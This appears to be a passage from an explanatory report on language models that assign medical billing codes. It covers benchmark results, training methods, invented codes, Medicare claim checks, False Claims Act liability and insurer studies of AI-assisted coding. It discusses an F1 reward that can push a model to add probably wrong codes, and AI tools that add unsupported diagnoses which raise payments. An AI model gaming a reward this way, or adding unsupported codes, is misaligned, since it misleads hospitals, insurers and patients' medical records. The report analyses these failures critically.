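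F1 rose for all four models tested, by 1.3 to 8.0 points depending on the model and the data. The larger models gained less. On MIMIC-IV, Qwen3-4B, which is about seven times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 58.2% to 59.5%. The researchers also trained two comparison versions of the smaller model to find the source of the gain.

| What Qwen3-0.6B writes | F1 on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ICD codes | 53.4% |
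| One new token for each code | 54.0% |
| Semantic identifiers shuffled among the codes | 53.7% |
| Semantic identifiers | 56.4% |

For a trained model, splitting codes into several tokens seems to matter less than whether the tokens are connected to clinical meaning. Giving each code its own token added only 0.6 points. Grouping related codes under shared tokens added more, but only together with the practice on profiles, and F1 fell to 54.3% without it.

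Tokenization could still be a cause. A model has to learn each new single-code token only from examples of that code, which makes rare codes harder to learn and may have hidden some of the benefit of these tokens. The result may also not apply to a model with no training in medical coding. And software allowed only valid codes in every version, so the experiment could not show whether splitting codes into several tokens leads models to write nonexistent ones.

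### Knowing which codes exist

To write only real codes from memory, a model needs some record of which ones exist. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, tested this by reversing the Mount Sinai task, giving eight models a code and asking for its name. Five of the eight, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, correctly named the chapter for every ICD code or range they were given, but the models had much more trouble with individual codes. They did better when the codes came in order from one part of the list than in random order, which suggests they used neighboring codes as clues.

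The researchers then mixed in fake codes, each made by slightly changing a real code, for example in its last digit. They told the models to name only the real ones. GPT-4 ignored 36% of the fakes, and the other seven models ignored none. When asked to pick out the fakes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each found 45%, and no other model found more than 27%.

The test was probably very small, because 36% and 45% match 4 and 5 out of 11. Lee and Lindsey also don't report how often the models called a real code fake, and a model that rejected every code would have found every fake. They report that models named common codes correctly and rare ones incorrectly, but they mislabel two of their examples. They give G89.0 as chronic pain and W56.01 as being struck by a sea lion, but the official list gives central pain syndrome and a dolphin bite.

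GPT-4's published answers are more informative than the scores. GPT-4 described T58.93XA as the toxic effect of chlorine gas, assault, initial encounter. The gas should be carbon monoxide, but the rest is right. The characters for assault and initial encounter follow patterns shared by many poisoning codes, but a model has to learn the gas separately. GPT-4 described S82.402H as a "nondisplaced" fracture of the "lateral malleolus", the bony bump on the outside of the ankle, in the left fibula, with delayed healing. The bone, the side and the delayed healing are right, but the official code is for an unspecified fracture of the shaft, so GPT-4 invented the fracture's type and location.

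These answers suggest that a model which has learned the general patterns but not every entry can combine familiar parts into a plausible code that is wrong or doesn't exist. This inference rests on a few answers by an old model, but it fits the Mount Sinai errors, which tended to begin after the first three characters. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), the preprint of the primary-care benchmark, suggests, without testing the idea, that the same weakness may partly explain why models choose codes too confidently even from a list of real ones.

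Reasoning at length before answering does not seem to fill in the missing details. In *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025), no model or setup achieved an F1 above 56%, and scores at the most specific level were typically below 12%. Chronic ischemic heart disease, the code group with the highest average F1, reached only 22% at that level.

### Answering when no code fits

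In the primary-care benchmark, about a third of the wrong answers were codes for expressions too vague to code. Born and colleagues propose that models may invent codes in a similar situation, when a phrase has no SNOMED CT code, because language models have difficulty declining to answer.

This can't be the main cause, because models also invent codes when a correct one exists. Every description in the Mount Sinai test had a correct code, yet about 12% of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers were nonexistent codes. The SNOMED CT results also support this conclusion. In one version of that test, the researchers marked phrases that had a code, and the model had to code all of them. In another, the model chose which phrases to code.

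| Share of codes that did not exist | Researchers marked the phrases | Model chose the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 17.8% |

All three models invented more codes when they had to code every marked phrase. A likely reason is that models can skip some difficult phrases when they choose which ones to code. Requiring an answer may therefore add some invented codes, but most still appear when models choose their own phrases.

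### Randomness in the output

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and more so at a higher temperature. One unlucky pick can change a digit and make the code wrong. Two studies of GPT-4 seem to disagree about how much this randomness matters.

Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai saw no meaningful difference in accuracy when they varied the temperature on 100 codes. Yu, who developed Hybrid-Code v2, reports that nonexistent codes fell from 18% to 9% of GPT-4's output when the temperature went from 0.7 to 0, while F1 barely changed, from 84% to 83%. Nonexistent codes can become less common without accuracy changing if a lower temperature mostly replaces them with real but wrong codes, or with no code at all. The Mount Sinai check measured only accuracy, and 100 codes would have been too few to measure a small change reliably.

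Yu's figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect, because those for the higher temperature contradict each other. But randomness is clearly not the whole explanation, since GPT-4 still wrote nonexistent codes at temperature 0. Falis and colleagues also set the randomness settings to zero, and fewer than one in ten of GPT-3.5's codes matched the bill. In the Mount Sinai test, GPT-3.5 repeatedly gave the same wrong codes, whereas random errors would have varied more.

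### Training on coded records

Another way to test these explanations is to train a model on records that already have codes, which gives it many more examples of codes but doesn't change how software splits them. Wang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models in three stages on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

1. **Learning from examples.** The model receives a summary together with the codes the hospital billed, and training makes it more likely to write those codes, token by token. It learns the required format and which codes are common.
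2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes eight different answers for the same summary. A program scores each answer, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.
3. **Hints about missed codes.** The researchers run the model on the training summaries and record which billed codes it misses. In half of the later training prompts, they name one to five of these codes and tell the model to include them. They choose rare and often-missed codes more frequently. The model gets no hints during the final test.

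The score in the second stage is the F1 of the whole answer, which works out as:

reward = 2 × correct codes / (proposed codes + reference codes)

Suppose the hospital billed five codes and the model proposes five, three of them correct. The reward, F1, is 6/10, or 0.60. If the model adds a sixth code, the reward rises to 8/11 (0.73) if the code is right and falls to 6/11 (0.55) if it is wrong. Adding the code raises the expected reward if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. In general, the threshold is half the current F1, so this reward can encourage a model to add codes that are more likely wrong than right.

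The reward also doesn't penalize nonexistent codes, as long as the answer contains some valid ones, because Wang and colleagues drop invalid codes before calculating it. If the model adds the nonexistent T84.034A to the five codes above, its reward is still 0.60. They also drop invalid codes in the final test, so the results don't show whether training reduced the number of invented codes.

These are Qwen3-4B's scores on the full set of MIMIC-IV codes, alongside those of PLM-ICD, the older program that scores a fixed list.

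| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, best of four prompts, no training | 24.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| After learning from examples | 58.5% | 46.8% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 54.2% | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| After hints about missed codes | 63.0% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 21.2% |
| PLM-ICD | 62.4% | 57.0% | 59.6% | 23.7% |

Training on examples made by far the largest difference, but the jump from 3% to 52% overstates how much the model learned about medicine. Before training, the model gave only about one valid code for every 15 the hospital had billed. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model ignoring the required format or writing invalid codes. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, reached about 15% on similar summaries without such training.

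Reinforcement learning added another 6.6 points but took about 160 hours on four high-end processors, compared with 24 hours for the first stage. It is unclear how much of this gain required reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on examples alone and reached 58.2% with ordinary codes, but the two scores are not directly comparable because their test covered only diagnoses and their software blocked invalid codes as the model wrote.

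Still, Qwen3-4B came within a point of PLM-ICD while writing ordinary codes with its usual tokens, so tokenization can't be an insurmountable obstacle, at least for common codes. This fits the small gain Cheng and colleagues got from giving each code its own token.

### Why rare codes remain hard

Training helped much less with rare codes, and no method in the table reached a macro-averaged F1 of 24%. On a test of only the 50 most common codes, Qwen3-4B scored 73.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with 73.5% for PLM-ICD. PLM-ICD's remaining lead on the full set of codes therefore comes from less common codes.

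The full set was also easier than real coding because Wang and colleagues removed codes that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. Even the macro-averaged scores therefore leave out the rarest codes. Most of the codes that Cheng and colleagues kept appeared ten times or fewer, and semantic identifiers raised the F1 for those codes only slightly, from 3.5% to 4.2%.

PLM-ICD scores every rare code on its list each time, whereas a language model has to write the code. Reinforcement learning can't directly help with a code that appears in none of the model's eight answers, because there is no successful answer to reward. The hints were meant to get around this by showing the model codes it had missed, but they raised macro-averaged F1 by only 0.6 points.

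PLM-ICD also scores poorly on rare codes. It never writes a code as text, so splitting codes into tokens can't be the reason it fails. A shortage of training examples is a more likely explanation, both for PLM-ICD and for programs that do write codes as text.

### Training on synthetic records

Writing artificial records is one way to get more examples of rare codes without training on private patient data. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, by researchers at the health records company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, describes a large test of this approach with Meta's Llama 3-70B. The researchers started with general descriptions of how real documents are structured and written, without patient details. For each artificial chart, they picked an ICD-10-CM code at random, added other conditions that could plausibly occur with it, and had a language model write the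 note. A search program then found candidate codes for each part of the note, and a language model chose among them to make the answer key.

Because language models tend to invent CPT codes, the researchers had the model write short descriptions of procedures, then matched those descriptions to the CPT catalog. This kept invented codes, the error they wanted training to correct, out of the training data.

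After training, F1 on held-out artificial charts rose from 18.0% to 70.4% for diagnoses and from 19.3% to 73.6% for procedures. The trained model reached 86.4% when only the broad category had to match, so the final details of a code were still the hardest part. Scores were consistently high for common categories but varied widely for rare ones. The researchers think unclear notes explain more of the remaining errors than a lack of examples does, but they did not test this separately.

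We should not expect 70% in a hospital, mainly because of how the test set was made. The same process produced the notes and answers for both training and testing, so a model can score well by learning that process's patterns, including its mistakes. Artificial notes may also lack the gaps and odd phrasing of real ones.

The study's expert review shows how much the scores depend on the answer key. Clinical experts accepted or rejected the codes in the answer keys of 100 artificial charts about advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances. Measured against the accepted codes, the trained model had 86% recall but only 32% precision, for an F1 of 44%. It proposed roughly 2.7 codes for each code the experts had accepted. On the automatic answer key, the same three subject areas had scored 84%, although the researchers averaged those results differently. The 32% precision may be somewhat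 too low, because the experts judged only codes already in the key, so a correct code missing from it would count as an error.

Training also lowered the model's average score on nine tests of medical knowledge from 82.9% to 79.9%. The largest drop, from 78.8% to 71.3%, was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The researchers did not test the model on real patient records, and they describe artificial data as a way to do early validation, not as a substitute for testing on real documents.

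## What happens to a wrong code after it is submitted

The model proposed three wrong codes for the hypothetical knee patient: T84.034A, which doesn't exist; Z96.659, which is too general; and D62, which is for an anemia that no doctor had diagnosed. If the hospital put all three on a claim to Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, software would stop the claim because of the first code. Once the hospital fixed that code, the other two would go through, and D62 could raise the payment.

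### Which checks stop which code

Hospital billing software usually makes the first check, comparing each code with the current list. Insurers run similar checks when a claim arrives. For example, one check in Optum's *Advanced Communication Engine Smart Edits* returns an inpatient claim if a secondary diagnosis code lacks required digits. A nonbillable code such as T84.03 would fail that check.

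Medicare pays private contractors to process its claims. CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025) describes how these contractors screen hospital claims with a program called the Medicare Code Editor. The program looks up every diagnosis and procedure code in a table of codes valid on the patient's discharge date. If it finds an invalid code such as T84.034A, the contractor returns the claim, and the hospital must check its records and enter the correct code. This usually causes delay and extra work. The harm is greater if a hurried employee substitutes the nearest valid code, because T84.032A would pass the check and wrongly record a loose artificial right knee.

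CMS's *Invalid Diagnosis Code Editing* (2004) instructed the contractors that handled doctors' claims to check each code against its start and end dates and reject claims with invalid codes. If a model learned a code before CMS retired it and still used it, the claim would fail this check.

Z96.659 passes a weaker check. Since April 2022, the Medicare Code Editor has flagged certain codes that leave the site or side of a condition unspecified when a more exact code is available. CMS limits this check to diagnoses that count as a complication or comorbidity and so can raise the payment, and having an artificial knee is not one of them. When the editor does flag a code, the hospital has to look for the side in the record. If nobody can determine it, the hospital enters a short standard remark explaining why.

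D62 passes every automatic check. The editor checks for contradictions within the claim, such as a 5-year-old with an enlarged prostate or a 78-year-old giving birth. (CMS switched off a similar check for conflicts between diagnosis and sex in October 2024.) D62 creates no contradiction because anemia is plausible in any adult who has just had surgery. The editor receives the patient's age, sex, discharge status, discharge date and codes, but not the doctors' notes. The Grouper, the program that assigns the DRG, "does not make any attempt to edit the data for accuracy", in CMS's words.

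| Check | T84.034A (nonexistent) | Z96.659 (overgeneral) | D62 (unsupported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own code table | Stops it | Passes | Passes |
| Medicare's table of valid codes | Claim returned | Passes | Passes |
| Medicare's check for unspecified codes | Does not apply | Passes, because the code does not affect severity | Does not apply |
| Medicare's checks for contradictions | Does not apply | Passes | Passes |
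| A person reading the patient record | Would find it | Would find it | Would find it |

A hospital that already makes its model choose from the official list gains little from the insurer's checks, because they mostly catch errors that the list already prevents. The checks do limit the number of codes, though. A Medicare inpatient claim has room for 25 diagnoses, so the roughly 56 codes that GPT-3.5 proposed per summary in the test by Falis and colleagues would not fit.

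Only someone who reads the patient's record can find an invented D62, and insurers review records for only some claims, often after they have paid. Some commercial insurers instead use software to cut payments. The American Hospital Association, a trade body for hospitals, objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) that these "downcoding" programs reduce payments without a review of the medical documentation, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal. The association has a financial interest, but its technical point seems right. Software that checks only the claim can't distinguish an invented D62 from a real one, so it will also underpay for patients who did lose a lot of blood.

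### What one unsupported diagnosis is worth

Medicare gives each DRG a relative weight and multiplies it by a base amount that varies with local wages. The current weights, which CMS publishes on CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026), took effect on October 1, 2026. A pacemaker manufacturer has converted some of them into national average payments, in Boston Scientific's *Summary of Final Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Medicare Policy and Payment Changes* (2026). For implanting a permanent pacemaker, they are:

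| DRG | Secondary diagnoses on the claim | Payment | Relative to DRG 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | No complication or comorbidity | $13,034 | 1.00 |
| 243 | At least one complication or comorbidity | $15,575 | 1.19 |
| 242 | At least one major complication or comorbidity | $23,080 | 1.77 |

The last column also gives the approximate ratio of the weights, since the base amount is the same for all three.

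Suppose a patient with no relevant secondary diagnosis gets a pacemaker, and a model adds D62, which counts as a complication or comorbidity, because of a drop in hemoglobin. The stay moves from DRG 244 to 243, and Medicare pays $2,541 (19%) more. A false major complication or comorbidity, such as septic shock, would instead add $10,046 (77%). The exact amounts may differ slightly because Boston Scientific based its figures on the rule CMS released in July, which CMS corrected in September.

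The same wrong code can also leave the payment unchanged. If the patient already has a genuine complication or comorbidity, adding D62 has no effect, because one is enough to reach the middle payment tier. CMS also publishes a list of secondary diagnoses that don't count alongside certain principal ones.

Some kinds of stay have fewer tiers. In CMS's current DRG manual, one ordinary comorbidity moves a simple pneumonia case from DRG 195 to 194, but it doesn't change the DRG for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), where only a major comorbidity counts. This October, CMS also merged the DRGs for replacing or revising a pacemaker into two tiers. Boston Scientific puts the payments at $13,371 and $24,130, so a false major diagnosis adds $10,759 and a false D62, an ordinary comorbidity, adds nothing.

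A model can also miss the only genuine comorbidity on a pacemaker claim, which puts the claim in a lower payment tier and loses the hospital the same $2,541.

### What the record has to contain

The official guidelines from CMS and NCHS allow D62 on a claim only if a doctor has diagnosed the condition and it required evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing or monitoring. If the record shows an abnormal laboratory value but no diagnosis, and the doctor ordered further tests or treatment because of that value, the coder may ask the doctor whether to add the diagnosis. A program that detects low hemoglobin should therefore prompt a question to the doctor instead of writing a code.

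Other rules cover invented detail. CMS and NCHS call it inappropriate to select a specific code that the record does not support. To code a condition as a complication of surgery, a coder generally needs documentation that the surgery caused it, not just that it happened afterward.

How coders report an uncertain diagnosis depends on the setting. If a hospital inpatient's final diagnosis is "probable pneumonia", the coder reports pneumonia as if it were established. For an outpatient with the same diagnosis, the coder must report the symptoms instead. To choose the right code, a model therefore needs information about where the patient received care and whether the diagnosis was still uncertain at discharge.

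Under the coding guidelines, a doctor's statement that a patient has a condition is enough for a coder to assign the code, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used. A code can therefore follow the rules even if most doctors would say that the patient did not have the condition. If an AI tool adds "acute blood loss anemia" to a draft note and the doctor signs it without noticing, a coding program will find written support for D62, and checking the code against the note will not reveal the error.

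### Who answers for the code

The False Claims Act (U.S. Code, *False claims*) is the main federal law against false billing. It applies to anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim for government money. A person acts knowingly if they know the information is false, deliberately avoid learning whether it is true, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

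An honest mistake does not meet this standard. A hospital that tests its software, samples the output and corrects the errors it finds has a good defense if it still submits one false D62. Its defense would be much weaker if its own audit had shown that many of the model's secondary diagnoses lacked support and it kept submitting them without review. The Act doesn't set an error rate at which carelessness becomes recklessness, so a court would have to consider what the hospital knew about the software and what it did to check the codes.

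A hospital found liable can owe far more than it was overpaid. It owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, adjusted for inflation. Suppose a hospital knowingly submitted 100 pacemaker claims with a false D62, each overpaid by $2,541. The government's loss would be $254,100, and triple damages would be $762,300. At one penalty per claim, the penalties would add at least $500,000 before the inflation adjustment. A court can reduce the damages to double the loss if the hospital reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before it knows of any investigation and before the government begins a case.

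Hospitals also can't ignore errors they discover later. Under the U.S. Code, keeping an overpayment creates an obligation to the government, and knowingly concealing or improperly avoiding that obligation is a violation even if the original claims were innocent. If a hospital finds out in June that its software has been adding false diagnoses since January, it has to fix the software and also deal with the claims it has already submitted with those diagnoses.

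Using software does not relieve a hospital of liability for the claims it submits, because the government cannot sue software. A software company could also be liable under the phrase "causes to be presented" in the False Claims Act if it knew that its product was adding unsupported diagnoses to claims, or recklessly disregarded signs that it was. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, so a coder who sees managers ignore such a problem could start a case. The Act covers claims that involve federal money, including many that go through contractors. A false code on a purely private insurance claim falls under other laws and the insurer's contract with the hospital.

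### Statements about AI-assisted coding

Neither the False Claims Act nor the general rules in the coding guidelines set a separate standard for codes that software proposed. Hospitals do not appear to be asking for one. The American Hospital Association writes that providers have "legal, ethical and contractual obligations" to ensure appropriate coding, and that human validation "remains essential" when they use AI. It rejects as unsubstantiated the insurers' claim that AI has inappropriately increased coding intensity, which is the number and severity of conditions billed per patient.

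The government was pursuing unsupported diagnoses before language models could write them. Wennberg and colleagues cite the health department's inspector general, who found that hospitals increasingly billed Medicare for higher-severity stays from 2014 to 2019 and considered many of those stays vulnerable to inappropriate payment.

Two recent cases involve insurers, which can receive more public money for members who appear sicker. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle the Justice Department's False Claims Act allegations. In May, Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare, accusing it of defrauding the state's Medicaid program of $100 million. The AHA cites both as disputes about upcoding, or making patients look sicker on paper than they are, and does not link either to AI. They are still relevant to AI-assisted coding because a false diagnosis leads to the same overpayment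 whether a person or a model proposed it.

The Food and Drug Administration generally does not regulate billing software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded administrative software for health facilities, including software for claims and billing, from the legal definition of a medical device. A hospital can therefore use a coding model whose accuracy the agency has never reviewed. The exclusion does not automatically cover a product that also helps doctors diagnose or treat patients.

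### Harm outside the payment system

A false code written for an insurer can later appear in a patient's records as a medical fact. In 2009, the Boston Globe reported on Dave deBronkart, a kidney cancer survivor who copied his records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC data, into an online service called Google Health. The copy listed conditions that he had never had, as far as he knew, including an aortic aneurysm. Much of the information had come from billing codes, though no language model was involved. A doctor who relied on that list in an emergency could have made a dangerous decision.

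Billing codes also affect hospitals' quality statistics. For most diagnoses on an inpatient claim, the hospital has to report whether the condition was present on admission. A false D62 marked "yes" makes the patient look sicker on arrival. If it is marked "no", it suggests the patient became anemic during the stay, possibly because of the surgery. Neither answer is correct for an invented diagnosis, but the choice can make the hospital's statistics look better or worse.

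Some of these statistics affect future payments. Medicare already has a measure of deaths after hospital stays for heart failure, and it plans to use one for readmissions after sepsis to calculate payment reductions from fiscal 2030, according to Boston Scientific. Both are risk-standardized, meaning Medicare compares a hospital's results with those expected for equally ill patients. Where this adjustment relies on billed diagnoses, false diagnoses raise the expected number of deaths or readmissions and make the hospital's actual results look better.

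Researchers who count diseases from claims can be misled in the same way. Wennberg and colleagues examined the use of D62, the code for acute blood loss anemia, in women who had given birth. At the hospitals where use of the code grew most, the share of maternity stays with the code rose from 4.0% in the second quarter of 2022 to 12.3% in the first quarter of 2025, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Someone looking only at the codes would conclude that this anemia had tripled. One Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth, and fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the condition.

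The audit is evidence of distorted data, but it does not show how many codes broke the rules. Under the guidelines, a doctor's statement is enough to support a code even if the patient does not meet the insurer's criteria. Mild anemia may need only iron, so a flat transfusion rate does not prove that the diagnoses were false. Wennberg and colleagues do not say how many cases the insurer reviewed, and insurers gain from showing that hospitals overbill. The audit also did not establish whether a person or a program had proposed the codes.

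A wrong code has less financial effect where hospitals are not paid more for each extra diagnosis. Many Canadian hospitals, for example, receive much of their money as a fixed annual budget, so adding D62 to a patient's record does not directly increase the payment for that stay. The wrong code still does the same harm to medical records and research data. Hospitals can also regain an incentive to add codes if a government uses the recorded severity of patients' illnesses to set the next year's budget.

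## Evidence from hospitals that already use AI in coding

American hospitals have used AI in documentation and billing long enough for insurers to look for its effects in claims data. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies, published two analyses in 2026. Both found that hospitals were billing for more secondary diagnoses without providing more treatment for those conditions. The association attributes part of the increase to AI, but its data are stronger evidence that the increase occurred than that AI contributed to it.

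### What hospitals are using

Hospitals use AI at several points between the patient's bedside and the bill.

| Task | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | An "ambient scribe" listens to the visit and drafts the note | The doctor, who edits and signs it |
| Summarizing | Condenses a patient's earlier notes | The doctor who reads the summary |
| Chart review before billing | Scans notes, lab results and problem lists for diagnoses to add | The doctor or coder, who accepts or rejects each suggestion |
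| Autonomous coding | Assigns the codes itself | The software, with whatever review the hospital arranges |

Unlike GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 working alone, these products can read the hospital's records, and a vendor can add code lists, coding rules and checks to the underlying model. The error rates from the laboratory tests therefore don't carry over to them. In the first of the two analyses, Wennberg and colleagues list Mount Sinai among the health systems working with CodaMetrix, an autonomous coding company. Mount Sinai's own researchers found that models in their base form were unsuitable for coding, but this doesn't contradict the health system's work with CodaMetrix, which sells a different kind of system.

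Surveys give only a rough idea of how many hospitals use such products. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* cites a 2023 survey in which 46% of hospitals and health systems used AI in billing, coding or claims, and federal data showing that AI use for billing then rose by 25 percentage points in a year. Wennberg and colleagues cite a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit respondents, in which 60% were testing or had fully deployed ambient listening and 45% were testing or had fully deployed autonomous coding. The 45% is only about 19 respondents, some of whom were only testing the software. By September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association was saying that more than 60% of hospital systems used AI coding tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

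None of these figures separates codes that a coder reviewed from codes that went straight onto a claim, so it is unclear how much AI coding runs without human review in 2026.

### The March 2026 analysis

Wennberg and colleagues studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They included only the kinds of stay that can fall into more than one payment tier, and called a stay complex if its secondary diagnoses put it in a higher tier. They calculated what the stays in 2024–2025 would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. The difference between that figure and the actual cost is their estimate of how much rising coding intensity added to costs.

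Suppose an insurer pays for 1,000 stays, at $12,000 for an ordinary stay and $20,000 for a complex one. If the complex share rises from 50% to 55%, 50 more stays cost an extra $8,000 each, and the method counts that $400,000 as the effect of coding intensity. Price increases don't affect the result, but anything that raises the complex share does, including patients being sicker.

The complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the largest increases, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest. The researchers take this gap as a sign that something changed at the first group. Part of the gap exists because that group was chosen for its large increases, but a 13-point rise in three years is still large. The researchers also attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity.

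Their main example is the anemia code D62 in women who had just given birth. They split the hospitals by how much each one's use of the code had grown. The last column below is the share of maternity stays with D62 divided by the share with a blood transfusion.

| Growth in use of D62 | Quarter | Stays with D62 | Stays with a transfusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | Q2 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5 |
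| Over 30% | Q1 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10 |
| 30% or less | Q2 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 7 |
| 30% or less | Q1 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 7 |

The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, which suggests that they had been missing some real anemia. Their rate rose to 12.3%, past the roughly 8% needed to catch up. Catching up could therefore explain about half of the increase, assuming that the two groups of hospitals treat similar patients. The fast-growing hospitals ended up with about ten anemia diagnoses for every transfusion, compared with seven at the others.

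The audit by one Blue Cross plan weakens that explanation, at least for the hospital system it examined. The share of the system's maternity stays with D62 rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024, but fewer than a fifth of the audited cases met clinical criteria. If those cases were typical of 2024, no more than 4.7% of maternity stays had both the code and an anemia that met the criteria. Previously missed real cases would then account for less than a quarter of the rise. But the plan chose this system because it was one of the largest outliers in the country, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

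### Where the dollar figures come from

The association has published several cost estimates that are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | What it covers | How the association made it |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | D62 in maternity stays | From the March claims data |
| $663 million | Inpatient care | No published calculation |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient care | No published calculation |
| $942 million | Inpatient care paid for by Blue Cross companies in 2024 and 2025 | Comparison with 2023 |

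Wennberg and colleagues give the $22 million as the total over their study period, while the association's web page gives it as the cost in one year. The $663 million and $1.67 billion figures appear on that web page and in the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, but not in the study. The study covers only inpatient claims, so the $1.67 billion outpatient figure must rest on other data.

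The association worded these estimates cautiously. The press release describes spending that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding nationwide, and the web page links the outpatient figure only to "more aggressive coding practices", without mentioning AI. *Payer study* (2026), from the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), stated the link more strongly, reporting that hospitals' AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending.

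The association's best attempt to connect the increase to AI was to look at hospitals that had announced they use AI, or whose vendors had. In the one result it gives, a facility's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. A single facility is too little evidence to establish a general effect. The association also reports that other hospitals "followed the same patterns" as known AI users, but it would be circular to use those patterns to identify which hospitals use AI and then cite them as evidence that AI causes the patterns.

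### The September 2026 analysis

The second analysis extends the claims data to the end of 2025. According to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), the $942 million is the added cost of more intensive care over two years, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses account for $653 million, or 69%. Blue Cross plans cover more than 100 million people, so the full amount is less than $5 per member per year.

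This figure and the $663 million from March shouldn't be added together or read as a trend, because they cover overlapping periods and use different baselines. The association also presented the March figure as a nationwide estimate but the September one as a cost to its own member companies.

This time the example was major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage in these patients rose 55%, and diagnoses of acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, rose 33%. Anemia diagnoses also rose, while transfusions did not. The size of these increases is hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 55% rise could mean going from 2% of patients to 3.1%, or from 20% to 31%.

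The association argues that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to detect. This is plausible for acidosis and anemia, which show up in blood tests, but less so for a partial blockage, which doctors usually diagnose from symptoms and scans. Software could find a blockage mentioned in a scan report, but it would not be inferring the diagnosis from a single laboratory value.

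### What claims data can't distinguish

A claim lists codes and treatments, but not the software that proposed the codes. The association therefore relies mostly on the fact that complex coding rose while hospitals were adopting AI. According to Bot Mutiny, Luke Chalker, who leads the association's data science, was more cautious with CNBC than in the association's own release, and said that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity".

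Even if AI did cause the increase, claims can't show whether the added diagnoses were true. The maternity data fit several explanations.

| Explanation | Anemia codes | Transfusions | What the records would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More women bled heavily | Rise | Usually rise | More blood loss and lower hemoglobin than before |
| Hospitals used to leave real, mild anemia off the bill | Rise | Flat | Similar blood results to before, with a doctor's diagnosis and some care |
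| Software flags low values that no doctor acted on | Rise | Flat | A low value, but no evaluation, treatment or monitoring because of it |
| Software adds anemia that the patient never had | Rise | Flat | Blood results that contradict the diagnosis |

The flat transfusion rate is good evidence against a surge in heavy bleeding, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. Shawn Stack of HFMA points out that doctors manage many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation.

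Stack's argument supports the diagnosis but not necessarily the payment, so an insurer can reasonably object to the cost even when every code is correct. D62 is on the list of complications and comorbidities however mild the anemia is, although RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* quotes the definition of that list as covering "significant acute disease". Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment.

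HFMA describes a separate study by Trilliant Health, a company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, of six large health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. From 2018 to 2024, office visits at all six shifted, by different amounts, toward codes for more intensive care, which pay more. Trilliant suggests that doctors may previously have undercoded, partly from fear of the False Claims Act. It considers fraud unlikely because that would require some conspiracy across unrelated health systems. This is a fair argument against deliberate fraud, but it does not rule out error, because if several hospitals install products with the same tendency to overcode, their bills will all rise without any conspiracy.

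### The replies, and who gains

In a fact sheet from August 2026, the AHA attributes rising complexity to an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines, and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care. These trends could explain a gradual rise across many kinds of stay, but they explain the maternity figures poorly. Aging would not triple the rate of anemia among new mothers at some hospitals while barely changing it at others, and new guidelines would have reached all the hospitals at about the same time.

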